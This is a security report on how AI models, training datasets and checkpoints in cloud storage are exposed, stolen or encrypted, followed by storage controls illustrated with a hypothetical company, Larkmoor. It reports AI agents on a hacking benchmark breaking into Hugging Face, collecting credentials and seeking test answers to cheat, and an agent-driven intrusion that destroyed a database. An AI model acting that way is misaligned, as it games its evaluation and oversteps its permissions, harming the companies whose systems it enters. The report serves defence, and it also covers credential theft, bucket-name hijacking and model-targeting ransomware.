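### Why credentials come first, and what goes unreported

AI-related names mattered most before the intrusions began, when they seem to have drawn attackers to the buckets in Sysdig's November case and to METR's server. After that, the attackers usually looked for credentials, and often then used models or computing at the owner's expense. This fits the objection to the argument from value that most criminals would prefer something they could use or sell at once.

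Intruders who open credentials first may still want something else more, though, because a stolen key rarely gives access to everything. Someone who wanted the contents of Larkmoor's release bucket but had a key that could only read handbooks would also start by looking for a better key. What intruders do after becoming administrators is better evidence of what they want, because they can then choose freely. In the November case, the intruder collected secrets, logs and internal data and then ran other companies' models. The JADEPUFFER agent used its administrator's password to destroy a database. Neither is known to have taken model weights, but two cases can't establish what intruders in general would do.

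The sample is also biased towards stolen model access, because this kind of abuse eventually appears on an invoice. Copying Larkmoor's final weights would add perhaps a dollar to its storage bill at typical prices for outgoing data, and if the company hadn't turned on logging for individual objects, there might be no other trace. METR took about three weeks to notice the use of $600,000 in credits. An organisation could easily take much longer to notice one copied file, or never find out.

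Security vendors' reports are also skewed by what vendors see and choose to publish. They draw on their customers' accounts and their own decoys, and they have more reason to publish a new technique than another stolen database. Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in 2024 and sells software that detects it. That commercial interest doesn't make its cases untrue, and METR, which sells no such product, independently described the same kind of theft. But because of the skew, counting the published cases can't show how often intruders choose one kind of file over another.

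Victims have their own reasons for not disclosing that a model was stolen, and the thief may have no reason to tell them about it. SiliconANGLE's article mentions several thefts from the second quarter of 2026 at media, healthcare and technology companies, which lost prompts, source code and models of their own. The attackers were extorting these companies, so they had to tell them what they had taken. A competitor or an intelligence service that copied the same files would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

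## Incident reports: models and datasets exposed, taken or attacked

Companies usually disclose the loss of a model or dataset because they have to warn customers, or because a researcher or criminal has already made the loss public. News reports tend to call all such cases leaks, but in some a bucket was left open and perhaps nobody visited it, while in others the owner knows that an intruder copied a dataset. In one case, the attacker tried to encrypt models instead of taking them.

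### Storage left open

302.ai, a service from a Hong Kong company, gives customers access to many developers' language models through one account. On 2 August 2026, researchers found that anyone could read one of its Azure storage buckets, which held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Images, video and audio took up about 98% of the space. The most sensitive files were some 144,000 chat logs and 26,000 compressed archives of conversations, which made up about 1% of all the files.

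The logs recorded customers' prompts, the model's replies and which model was used. Some included home addresses and dates of birth, and others came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. A competitor could also use the logs to train its own model by distillation.

Cybernews told the company on 11 August and found the bucket closed on 8 September, 37 days after the discovery. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals accessed or downloaded anything, but only the owner's logs would show other visitors, so theft remains possible. It isn't clear how long the bucket had been open before August.

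In 2023, the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link for downloading training data, but that the link opened an entire storage account containing 38 terabytes. Microsoft meant to share the machine-learning files, but the account also held private files, including backups of two employees' computers, and the damage came from exposing those.

### Test answers at Hugging Face

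In one case, the intruders clearly wanted datasets. In July 2026, AI agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and it didn't know which language model had driven the agents.

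The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were working on a test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions for the test, and looked for secret information that would help them cheat. Fortune (2026) also reports that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers.

This fits the prediction that an agent's target depends on its task, but it is weak evidence of what thieves want. The agents valued the solutions because they were taking the test, whereas a criminal with the same access might have looked for customers' private models or for something to sell. Like human intruders, the agents collected cloud credentials, which they needed to get further into the company's systems. Hugging Face says the datasets were accessed but doesn't say whether the agents copied them.

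### Suppliers that hold other companies' data

Companies that train or run models or label data for others hold many customers' machine-learning artifacts in one place. Wiz researchers demonstrated the risk before any of the 2026 cases. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how they broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run customers' models. Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, said they had accessed millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code. The providers fixed the faults after Wiz reported them. The researchers were testing how well the services kept customers apart, so the figure measures how much was within reach rather than how much a thief would have taken.

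Mercor, another supplier, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach in April 2026, but reports that the intruders had reached its customers' datasets remained unconfirmed (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Mercor linked the breach to an attack on LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. A group known as TeamPCP had hidden code in LiteLLM that collected credentials. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, so the group was probably not after Mercor's datasets in particular.

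Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain internal messages, records from a ticketing system and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim. It's unclear from the samples whether the gang had any customer's dataset, since extortionists may exaggerate what they have or hold back the most valuable files to keep pressure on the victim.

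### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI gives more than 10,000 customers access to open-weight models, and some also use it for training. Its two breaches in October 2026 are the best-documented case of criminals reaching machine-learning artifacts at a supplier.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. According to an early version of the company's bulletin, summarised in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), somebody had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. At that point, Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts.

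The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran a program there, which gave them access to more customer data. Fireworks disclosed this on 9 November in an updated notice that also included findings from Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team it had hired to investigate.

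Press accounts differ on what the intruders accessed. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders stole credentials and account and billing information in the first breach. In the second, they gained access to internal data, invoices, payment history, datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia summarises the same notice but lists model weights as well as datasets.

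UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the second breach exposed tens of thousands of files. It says the first breach involved datasets and "partially created" models. These may have been checkpoints, but the article doesn't explain the phrase. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, mentions some datasets but no models.

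Some of these differences are easy to explain. Greig's "other AI-related data" could include weights, and the early bulletin described only what Fireworks had found by then. The accounts also disagree about which breach affected the datasets, and they can all be right only if both breaches did. Together, the accounts make it likely that intruders reached model weights, but they don't establish how many models were involved, who owned them or whether anyone copied the files.

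The owners matter because Fireworks mainly works with open-weight models, so probably only versions that customers had trained further would be worth stealing.

### What the breaches meant for customers

Uber, Notion and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, all reported consequences. Inc. Russia gives their scale for Uber and Notion, and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* for Cursor.

| Customer | Data affected | Reported scale |
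|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers | Nearly 150,000 drivers |
| Notion | Transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant | Less than 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor | Records of sessions with its AI coding agent | Less than 0.05% of users |

Uber's timeline suggests that the first breach reached more than keys. According to da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*, Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, and by 13 October Uber had determined that somebody had accessed personal information. The second breach happened more than a week after that. Fireworks may not have regarded the drivers' records as training data, so the early bulletin could have been accurate but still given customers too favourable an impression.

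This breach exposed the licence details because Uber had shared data with an AI supplier. Larkmoor similarly sends a sample of its raw notes to an outside labelling firm.

Notion probably lost its transcripts in the second breach. It had used Fireworks to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that showed companies how their staff used AI. Fireworks contacted Notion on 2 November, nine days after the intruder reached the development machines. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that the breach at first seemed to involve only synthetic test data. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and Notion had a confirmed list two days later.

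The transcripts included everything users had typed, including any password or access key pasted into a conversation. Most didn't include the author's name or the workspace's number. Removing names makes it harder to tell who wrote a transcript, but anyone who finds a working key in the text can still use it.

### A copied dataset that contained keys

Of these examples, Cursor's is the clearest case of someone using a stolen key to copy a dataset from a bucket. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, had publicly linked the attack on Cursor to keys stolen from Fireworks but called the link preliminary. Cursor confirmed it in a report on 13 November.

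Cursor had given Fireworks an access key for a bucket it used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that Fireworks exposed this key and that an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. The bucket was read-only, so the attacker couldn't change the files. It isn't clear which of the two breaches exposed the key, though the environment variables in the first are an obvious possibility.

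The copied files were traces (records of users' sessions with the coding agent), mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and TecnoAndroid explains that Cursor could therefore use them for training. Some still contained credentials. These affected less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but they let the attacker into online services that the company used for its own work. There the attacker found archived source code, customer-support data and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

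On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's add-on marketplace. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The altered copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computers of people who installed it. According to Cursor, an important step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights (CNA, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*).

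The attacker's reason for copying the traces isn't known. Their only known use was to extract credentials, as is usual in published intrusions. But records of a good coding agent at work could also help a developer train another one. Infobae reports that OpenCode and CommandCode, two other companies attacked in the same period, attributed their incidents to attempts at distillation. The attacker could have wanted the traces for both reasons, or copied the bucket without knowing what was in it.

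The incident shows how a training dataset can lead to a much larger intrusion, even when few of its records contain a credential. The key was for a bucket set up to share data, and no report of the incident mentions other kinds of file there, so copying the bucket's contents doesn't show that the attacker preferred datasets.

### Whether the intruders wanted the models

According to Greig, investigators attributed the first Fireworks breach to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. UA.News reports that Fireworks believes the attackers may have intended to sell access to language models. Fireworks considers its breaches part of a larger series of LLMjacking attacks.

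Wiz's research supports this explanation for the first breach. Infobae reports that Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that disclosed security incidents between October and early November, which Wiz calls Black October. According to the public reports, attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident.

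Wiz also tracked keys belonging to two customers of one affected platform. In both cases, somebody tested the key with a single request within 30 minutes of getting it. Help Net Security describes a similarly cautious group that collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

The first customer's key received only 14 to 120 requests a day at first. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second key turned up after a week in what seemed to be a resale operation, which made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. At list prices, the two customers probably lost more than $100,000 in total. There is no comparable public record of anyone using or selling the datasets and models from Fireworks.

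The motive for the second breach is less certain. UNN reports that nobody had yet identified those responsible, and the intruder had reached development machines where internal files, datasets and possibly models were available. Running a program there could have been an attempt to use the computing power, collect data or find more keys. Wiz found no flaw common to all the attacks on AI platforms and too little evidence to attribute them to one group, so the motive for the first breach doesn't establish the motive for the second.

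Even if money was the motive in both, the datasets could have been a target, since a supplier holds the customer records of many companies. But no group had publicly claimed responsibility when da Costa wrote, which makes a public extortion campaign less likely. The available evidence best fits intruders who were looking for credentials and found models and datasets along the way.

### Ransomware aimed at model files

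An attacker can also make money from a model without copying it. In July 2026, the operator of JADEPUFFER, the agent-driven intrusion that opened credential files and destroyed a database, returned with ransomware called ENCFORGE. It encrypts files and leaves a note telling the owner to make contact within seven days or lose the decryption key permanently.

Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including formats for model weights, checkpoints, vector indexes and datasets. Clark names 22 formats in these groups, about one in eight of the total. The list also includes documents and password stores, so ENCFORGE could damage many companies that have never trained a model.

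The program's built-in instructions are better evidence of deliberate selection than its long list of formats, since the program's author could have just added every format they could think of. The instructions explain how to add more file types, using adapters and an older format for model weights as examples. Whether a person or a language model wrote them, the instructions were meant for using the program on computers that held such files.

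Sysdig found nothing in ENCFORGE that could send files to another computer. It also saw no evidence that the operator took data out by other means during the session. Many ransomware groups copy files before encrypting them so they can threaten to publish them even if the victim has backups, but with ENCFORGE by itself, an operator can only demand payment for decrypting the files.

The attackers' choice of targets therefore shows that they are interested in destroying models rather than owning them. The usual obstacles to profiting from stolen weights don't apply, and the attack can succeed as long as the model is expensive for its owner to replace.

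ENCFORGE has no network functions, so it can't connect to a storage service by itself. It could presumably still encrypt files in a bucket if the infected machine had mounted the bucket as a folder with write access. At Larkmoor, an infected training machine with such access could put all forty checkpoints at risk.

Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a typical customised model would cost a company between $75,000 and $500,000. The estimate covers several training runs and the engineers' time, but Clark doesn't show the calculation, and Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks. A company with a backup of the model would lose only the work done since that backup. Clark explains that a backup can be restored, though he earlier writes that a company can't restore encrypted model files. If the training data were lost too, the company would have to reconstruct the dataset before it could train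 the model again.

Clark doesn't identify a company that lost a model to ENCFORGE. The operator tried to use ENCFORGE on the Langflow server from the first operation, after Sysdig had published its report on that operation. A real owner would probably have fixed the server by then, which is another reason to suspect it was a decoy. Clark took a label in the operator's commands as a sign that the server was one of several targets, so there may be victims who have not come forward.

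## Controls that keep storage private

Cloud providers' settings can stop people without a credential from reading a bucket, but they don't stop an intruder with a working key. To limit what that intruder can do, an owner has to restrict what each key can access, where it works and how long it lasts.

### Blocks on public access

New S3 buckets have always been private by default, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*, but someone can make a bucket public later. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore each added a setting that overrides public grants.

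Amazon added Block Public Access to S3 in 2018. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes four settings, two for access control lists and two for bucket policies. In each pair, one setting blocks new public grants and the other overrides existing ones. Turning on only the settings for new grants therefore leaves existing public buckets exposed. The settings can apply to one bucket or a whole account. At account level, they cover existing and future buckets, and nobody can override them for a single bucket.

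Microsoft introduced a similar switch for storage accounts in 2020 (*Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts*). If an owner turns public access off for the account, every request needs authorisation, whatever the settings on its containers. Google's version can cover a bucket, a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation (Google Cloud, *Public access prevention*). It blocks grants to all authenticated users as well as to anonymous visitors, so it also protects owners who mistakenly think "authenticated" means only their colleagues.

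The providers later turned these switches on for new storage, though sometimes only for certain ways of creating it. The dates for Google come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes*.

| Provider | Switch available | On by default for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | 2018 | Buckets made in the web console from 2018, and all new buckets from April 2023 |
| Azure | July 2020 | Storage accounts made in the web portal from September 2023, and by other methods from November 2023 |
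| Google Cloud | July 2021, as a preview | Buckets made in the web console from September 2022 |

In 2022, S3 turned on Block Public Access by default for buckets created in the console, but not for those created by scripts. This matters because companies often use scripts to create the buckets for a training run.

At Google Cloud, a bucket made outside the web console has the block only if somebody sets it on the bucket or at a higher level. The policies that Google Cloud enforces for organisations created since 3 May 2024 don't include the block, but one of them limits sharing to accounts from the customer's own organisation, which should prevent most accidental public grants. These stronger defaults do not affect organisations that already existed (De Burgh and Kapoor, 2024, *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers*).

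### Why old buckets stay open

AWS promised "no change for existing buckets" in its *Advanced Notice* (2022). In *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*, Chakraborti (2023) said existing storage accounts would also be unaffected and explained how customers could opt new ones out of the changes.

The exception is understandable, because a provider can't tell from the permissions alone whether an open bucket is a leak or a website, and closing them all at once would break many sites. But the exception leaves the decision to owners who may have forgotten the bucket or misunderstood the change. One customer who received Microsoft's notice, *We're changing two default security settings*, posted it online to ask whether it applied to existing accounts.

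If a Larkmoor engineer opened a bucket in 2021 to share sample images, the new defaults would not have closed it. The company could close it in minutes with an account-wide block, but finding out what depends on the bucket would take longer. Google Cloud recommends listing public files before applying the block. Its audit logs don't record access to public files, so the owner has to set up separate usage logs to see who relies on them. The block can take ten minutes to work, and caches elsewhere on the internet may keep serving copies for another hour under the default setting.

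A company with many accounts has to make sure the block is on in every one. Since 2025, AWS has let customers apply one policy to all their accounts, and new accounts inherit it (*Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement*, 2025). According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, the administrators of individual accounts can't change the setting while the policy applies. If the company detaches the policy, each account's earlier settings return.

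Old public grants can also take effect again, because Google's block on public access overrides them without deleting them. Suppose Larkmoor blocks public access to its bucket of sample images, forgets the old grant and starts saving checkpoints there. If somebody later lifts the block for a product demonstration, both the images and the checkpoints could become public. Owners should therefore delete old grants while the block is on, and let only a few people lift the block.

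It's harder to establish how many exposures the new defaults have prevented. The index that Zukas used in March 2026 still listed more than 500,000 open buckets at five providers, but that count doesn't show how many predate the defaults or are public on purpose. A fair test would compare buckets created before and after a default changed, to see what share of each group is open. Outsiders can estimate an open bucket's age from the dates of its files, but they can't see those dates in a closed bucket.

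### Names that are hard to guess

A random name makes it impractical for outsiders to find storage by guessing. If each of twelve characters is chosen at random from the 26 letters and ten digits, there are 36¹² possible names, about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. Trying them all at 10,000 guesses a second would take about 15 million years.

| Random characters | Possible names | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
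| 4 | 1.7 million | Less than 3 minutes |
| 6 | 2.2 billion | 2.5 days |
| 8 | 2.8 trillion | 9 years |
| 12 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 15 million years |

On average, a searcher would find the name after trying half the possibilities. Someone who could guess a thousand times faster would still need up to 15,000 years for twelve characters, but only about three days for eight. The calculation holds only if a program chose the characters at random. A date or a project code of the same length is much easier to guess. Putting the company's name in front of the random part doesn't make that part easier to guess, but anyone who comes across the full name will know whose bucket it is.

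People can find a random storage name without guessing it if it has leaked through DNS, code or a web page. The leaked random names in the honeybucket study attracted visitors. Once a random name is on a list that scanning software uses, it gives no more protection than an ordinary one.

S3 has no way to rename a bucket, so an owner can't replace a leaked bucket name in seconds, as they could a leaked password. Larkmoor would have to create a new bucket, copy nearly four terabytes of checkpoints into it and correct every script that used the old name. The new name could then leak in the same ways. Random names keep the names of customers and unannounced products out of public view and reduce the number of visitors who might notice a mistake in the permissions, but the mistake can still expose files to someone who learns the bucket's name.

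### Deleted buckets and reused names

As AWS warns, programs and DNS records may still refer to a deleted bucket when another customer claims its name.

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began testing how often this happens. It searched sources such as code, software documentation and deployment instructions for references to S3 buckets that no longer existed. *8 Million Requests Later* reports that the company registered about 150 of these names and logged more than eight million requests over two months, some from government and military networks and from banks. The requests were for files such as software updates and virtual machine images, and watchTowr could have answered them with malicious ones. The storage and logging cost a little over $400.

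A 2012 security advisory on the website of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still linked to one of the abandoned buckets for a software patch. AWS later took over all the bucket names so that nobody could misuse them.

The average was about 53,000 requests per bucket, but watchTowr chose names linked to governments, large companies and popular software, so most deleted buckets would probably get far fewer. Even a few requests could be enough for an attack on a training system. If a script downloads its starting model from a deleted bucket, the new owner of the name can supply a different file, and some model-weight formats can run code when loaded.

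Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* describes tests in which an attacker with permission to delete a bucket could delete it, recreate it under the same name in another account, and receive the files that an automatic service kept sending to that name. This worked with S3's replication and several Google services. In Azure, it worked only between subscriptions belonging to the same organisation, because Azure doesn't release a deleted storage account's name to other organisations for several days. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, and Google has since changed how such services interact with the buckets they write to.

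The account-specific names that AWS introduced on 12 March 2026 remove both risks for buckets that use them, because nobody else can register those names. AWS also lets a company require these names, which prevents its engineers from creating new buckets in the shared pool. In Amazon's Northern Virginia region, the suffix on these names takes up 26 of the 63 characters allowed, leaving 37, which is plenty for a random part.

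Existing buckets keep their old names, so their owners need other precautions. The simplest is to empty an unwanted bucket but keep it, so that nobody else can take its name. Programs can also include the expected owner's account number in their requests, and S3 will refuse the request if the bucket belongs to somebody else. Unit 42 recommends allowing very few people, and hardly any programs, to delete buckets.

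### Credentials that expire

Scripts on a cloud training machine don't need to contain an access key. The provider can recognise the machine and issue it a temporary credential, which typically lasts an hour or a few hours. The machine renews its credential automatically, and a copy found in a log months later will have expired.

Google Cloud prevents users in organisations created since May 2024 from creating persistent keys for service accounts, the identities that programs use. De Burgh and Kapoor explain that most programs can prove their identity more safely. If a program can't do so, they advise customers to make an exception only for the projects that need it.

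In El Yadmani and colleagues' study, 25 owners blocked access to a leaked file but didn't cancel the credential in it. Temporary credentials would have helped them by expiring automatically.

Credential expiry does little to stop a fast intruder, such as the one in Sysdig's November 2025 case, who became an administrator within eight minutes. An intruder who controls the training machine can also use each new credential it receives. In both situations, limiting a credential's permissions matters more than shortening its lifetime.

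### Listing, reading and separate accounts

S3 and Google Cloud let an owner grant the right to read files without the right to list them. A machine that serves Larkmoor's model needs to read only one file, whose name it already knows, so it doesn't need listing rights. Without those rights, an intruder who steals the machine's credential can't use it to find out what else is in the bucket. Since 2017, Google Cloud has also returned "access denied" instead of "not found" for a missing file if the requester isn't allowed to list the bucket. Someone without listing or reading rights therefore can't learn which files exist by trying names.

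Preventing a credential from listing buckets and files would have slowed the JADEPUFFER agent's search, because the agent listed all of them before choosing what to open. It might not have stopped the search, because scripts on a compromised machine often contain file names and training software tends to use predictable ones. The owner should therefore limit which files a credential can read, even if it can't list them.

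Ready-made roles can undo this separation. In August 2023, Google Cloud introduced a role that lets its holder create, view, list, update and delete files. A training machine with that role could delete every checkpoint in the bucket, although it only needs to save new ones and read the latest. Such roles save time, but a small team may not notice that they include unnecessary rights.

Narrow permissions offer little protection against an intruder who can change them. An intruder who becomes an administrator of an account can usually reach everything in it, but has no rights in a separate account unless somebody has granted them. Larkmoor could use one account for raw notes and cleaning, one for training, one for serving customers and one for files it publishes. A flaw in the serving software would then not give an intruder direct access to the raw notes.

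Keeping published files in a separate account also makes it easier to block public access. Amazon's account-wide block allows no exceptions for single buckets, so a company that keeps its website's images in the same account as its checkpoints can't turn it on without breaking the website. If the company moves the images to a separate account, it can block public access in all its others. Google Cloud similarly advises customers to lift its block only for the project that contains the public bucket.

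Separate accounts still have to exchange files. The program that copies finished weights from the training account to the serving account needs access to both, so an intruder who takes over the program gets the same access. The separation also fails if one person administers all four accounts with one password, or if somebody stores the keys to all four in one place.

### Limits on where a credential works

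An owner can also configure a bucket to refuse requests from outside particular networks. An outsider who finds a key for Larkmoor's training machines in public code then can't use it to reach the bucket, even if the key has the right permissions, unless they can also get into one of the permitted networks.

A second kind of limit controls where an organisation's own machines and services may send data. Unit 42 recommends such limits on AWS and Google Cloud because they can stop programs from writing to somebody else's bucket. They would interrupt attempts to divert files to a bucket with a reused name, though Unit 42 notes that Amazon's version has some limitations. According to Chakraborti, new Azure storage accounts also now block automatic copying to another organisation's account by default.

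Neither kind of limit stops an intruder from using the data where it is, as one did in the Google Cloud case that Mandiant investigated.

Network limits are also easy to get wrong. Staff work from home, outside suppliers need some of the files, and the provider's own services may send requests from addresses the owner didn't expect. Each exception weakens the limit, but leaving out a necessary one could stop the serving machines from loading the model. The training bucket is a good place for Larkmoor to start, because few people need to reach it and an error there wouldn't affect customers.

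### Keys inside stored files

A key stored in a bucket can expose far more than the bucket itself. Companies can avoid much of this risk by keeping passwords and keys in a dedicated secrets service, which provides them to a program when needed and can log each request. Developers then don't need to save them in a configuration file next to the model.

Infrastructure state files need more care because the set-up tool creates them and may write passwords into them. They should be in a separate bucket that only the set-up tool can read. The JADEPUFFER agent prioritized these files in its search.

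Datasets can contain keys that no engineer put there, as Cursor's session records did. Before anyone saves a dataset, software can search it for text in the format of a key, but the search will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Even a cleaned dataset therefore needs narrow permissions.

When somebody finds a working key in a file, the owner should cancel the key first and then remove the file.

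### Links with an expiry date

Shareable links need a separate control because they work even when the bucket is private. Google Cloud says its block on public access doesn't affect them. A program with a suitable key can create a link by calculating a signature for a particular file and expiry time. It can do this without contacting the storage service, so the provider may have no list of existing links.

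Without such a list, an owner depends heavily on the expiry time. S3 and Google Cloud allow at most seven days for links made with their current signing methods. An Azure link signed with a storage account's key can last for years and open the whole account. A link with too wide a scope caused Microsoft's 2023 exposure. To cancel a link early, an owner may have to replace the key that signed it, which can interrupt other programs that use it.

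Larkmoor's outside labelling firm needs only a sample of the raw notes. Larkmoor could share that one file through a read-only link that expires after a day. Even the 14 gigabytes of final weights would take less than 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, so few transfers need a link that lasts a week. An expired link doesn't remove copies already downloaded, and the firm's own storage may be less secure than Larkmoor's.

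### Storage on a company's own servers

Some companies run object storage on their own machines, often with software that accepts the same requests as S3. Training programs then need few changes, but the cloud providers' default protections don't apply, so the company has to set up equivalent ones itself.

The store that the JADEPUFFER agent searched still had its default password. The owner of such a store should change the password before connecting it to a network and keep its management page off the internet. Each program also needs its own account with limited rights, because the administrator's password usually gives access to every bucket. Someone also has to install security updates, which a cloud provider would otherwise do.

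Keeping the store off the internet isn't enough by itself, because an attacker who has entered another server may be able to reach the store from there, as the JADEPUFFER agent did. An owner should try to list the store's contents without a password, both from outside the network and from an ordinary machine on it.

### Who needs what at Larkmoor

With these controls, Larkmoor can replace the single key in all its scripts with permissions based on what each program or person does. The jobs in the table are programs the company runs as needed.

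| Files | May list | May read | May write | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw notes | Cleaning job | Cleaning job | Export job | Automatic rule, after the team has checked the cleaned dataset |
| Cleaned dataset | Training machines | Training machines | Cleaning job | Data administrator |
| Checkpoints | Training machines, evaluators | Training machines, evaluators, release job | Training machines | Automatic rule that keeps the latest few |
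| Final weights | Release job | All serving machines | Release job | Release administrator |
| Adapter | Release job | Serving machines for equine clinics | Release job | Release administrator |
| Vector index | Search service | Search service | Index-building job | Automatic rule that removes old versions |

An intruder with a serving machine's credential could copy the final weights but couldn't read the raw notes or alter the model. An intruder with the search service's credential could copy the handbooks but not the weights. The training machines remain the most attractive target because they can read both the cleaned dataset and the checkpoints. Larkmoor could limit each machine to the files for its current training run. Google Cloud's managed folders, for example, let an owner set permissions for part of a bucket.

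Nobody in the table can change permissions as part of their ordinary work. That right should belong to a separate administrator account that people use only when necessary. On Azure, the company would also have to check who can retrieve the storage account's keys, since anyone with those keys could bypass all the permissions in the table.

The columns for writing and deleting overlap because, on S3, a program that saves a file under an existing name replaces the old file, even if it has no right to delete anything. Ransomware such as ENCFORGE, running on a training machine that can only write, could therefore ruin the stored checkpoints. Versioning keeps the replaced files, as long as the training machines can't delete old versions.

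Since November 2023, Google Cloud has also let owners protect individual files from being deleted or overwritten until a set date. Larkmoor could protect its final weights this way for as long as customers use them. If it protected each checkpoint for three days, it would keep about nine at a time, totaling less than a terabyte. The automatic rule could delete each one when its protection ends.

The table replaces Larkmoor's old single key with nine separate identities, not counting the administrators. Setting them up might take a few days, and somebody has to update them whenever the company adds a program. If that is too much at first, the team could start by giving the raw notes their own account and the serving machines their own credential. Those two changes would keep the pet owners' details away from the machines that strangers are most likely to reach.

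## Controls that detect a search and limit the loss

Even if Larkmoor divides its permissions carefully, someone may steal a working credential. The loss then depends on how soon the company notices and how much the thief can copy or destroy before someone revokes the credential. To judge either, the company needs to know which files it has.

### Finding every copy

RAND recommends that developers keep model weights only on servers, and either prevent staff from making unapproved copies or regularly search the network for such copies. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops. RAND asks developers to track copies at the second of its five security levels, because other controls depend on this tracking.

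The team could start by listing the buckets in all its accounts and regions and finding every file above a few gigabytes. Comparing the files' fingerprints, short codes calculated from their contents, will then find exact copies under other names. It won't find a copy that an engineer has converted to another format, so the team also has to ask the people who trained and tested the model where they put it. The list should also include old versions, automatic copies in other regions and samples sent to suppliers.

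Each entry needs an owner, a reason for keeping the file, a deletion date and a sensitivity label. A file made from sensitive data should keep that data's label until someone has checked the file. Larkmoor's cleaned dataset could move down a level once the team confirms that the script removed the pet owners' details. The vector index has to keep its label because it contains the text of the clinics' handbooks. Models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a checkpoint's label should reflect that data as well as the cost of training.

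Once Larkmoor has released its model, it could keep the last of the forty checkpoints and delete the others, reducing nearly four terabytes to 98 gigabytes. Researchers may want to keep one or two earlier checkpoints in case they need to investigate a fault. If the bucket has versioning enabled, the deletion rule must also cover old versions.

### Logs that an intruder can't edit

On AWS, the ordinary activity log shows who asked for a list of the account's buckets. Logging who read particular files costs extra, so Larkmoor could start logging in the buckets that hold raw notes, checkpoints and final weights. Each record should show the credential, the file, the time, the sender's address and the amount of data.

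An intruder who becomes an administrator may be able to delete logs kept in the same account. RAND's second level therefore requires a logging system that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Keeping logs in a separate account that nobody uses for everyday work gives much the same protection.

Complete logs also help an owner work out what it has lost. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct their sequence in hours, work that usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

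Hugging Face later used records to determine that the loss of customer content was limited to test solutions in five datasets, according to Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software. Without those records, it might have had to warn many more customers.

### Alerts on unusual breadth and volume

An intruder using a stolen credential usually behaves differently from the program it belongs to. Brucato and Clark advise owners to watch for a user or role that lists resources across many regions. They also recommend an alert when someone reads the findings of the tool that checks an AWS account for excessive permissions, because an intruder can use those findings to choose the next target.

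Larkmoor's programs do the same few things every day, so it can write fairly precise rules.

| Credential | Normal use | Reason for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Serving machine | Reads the final weights when it starts | Tries to list a bucket, or reads the weights again without restarting |
| Training machine | Reads the cleaned dataset and saves a checkpoint about every eight hours | Reads several old checkpoints |
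| Cleaning job | Reads the raw notes after each export | Reads them at any other time |
| Search service | Reads the vector index | Sends requests from an unfamiliar network |

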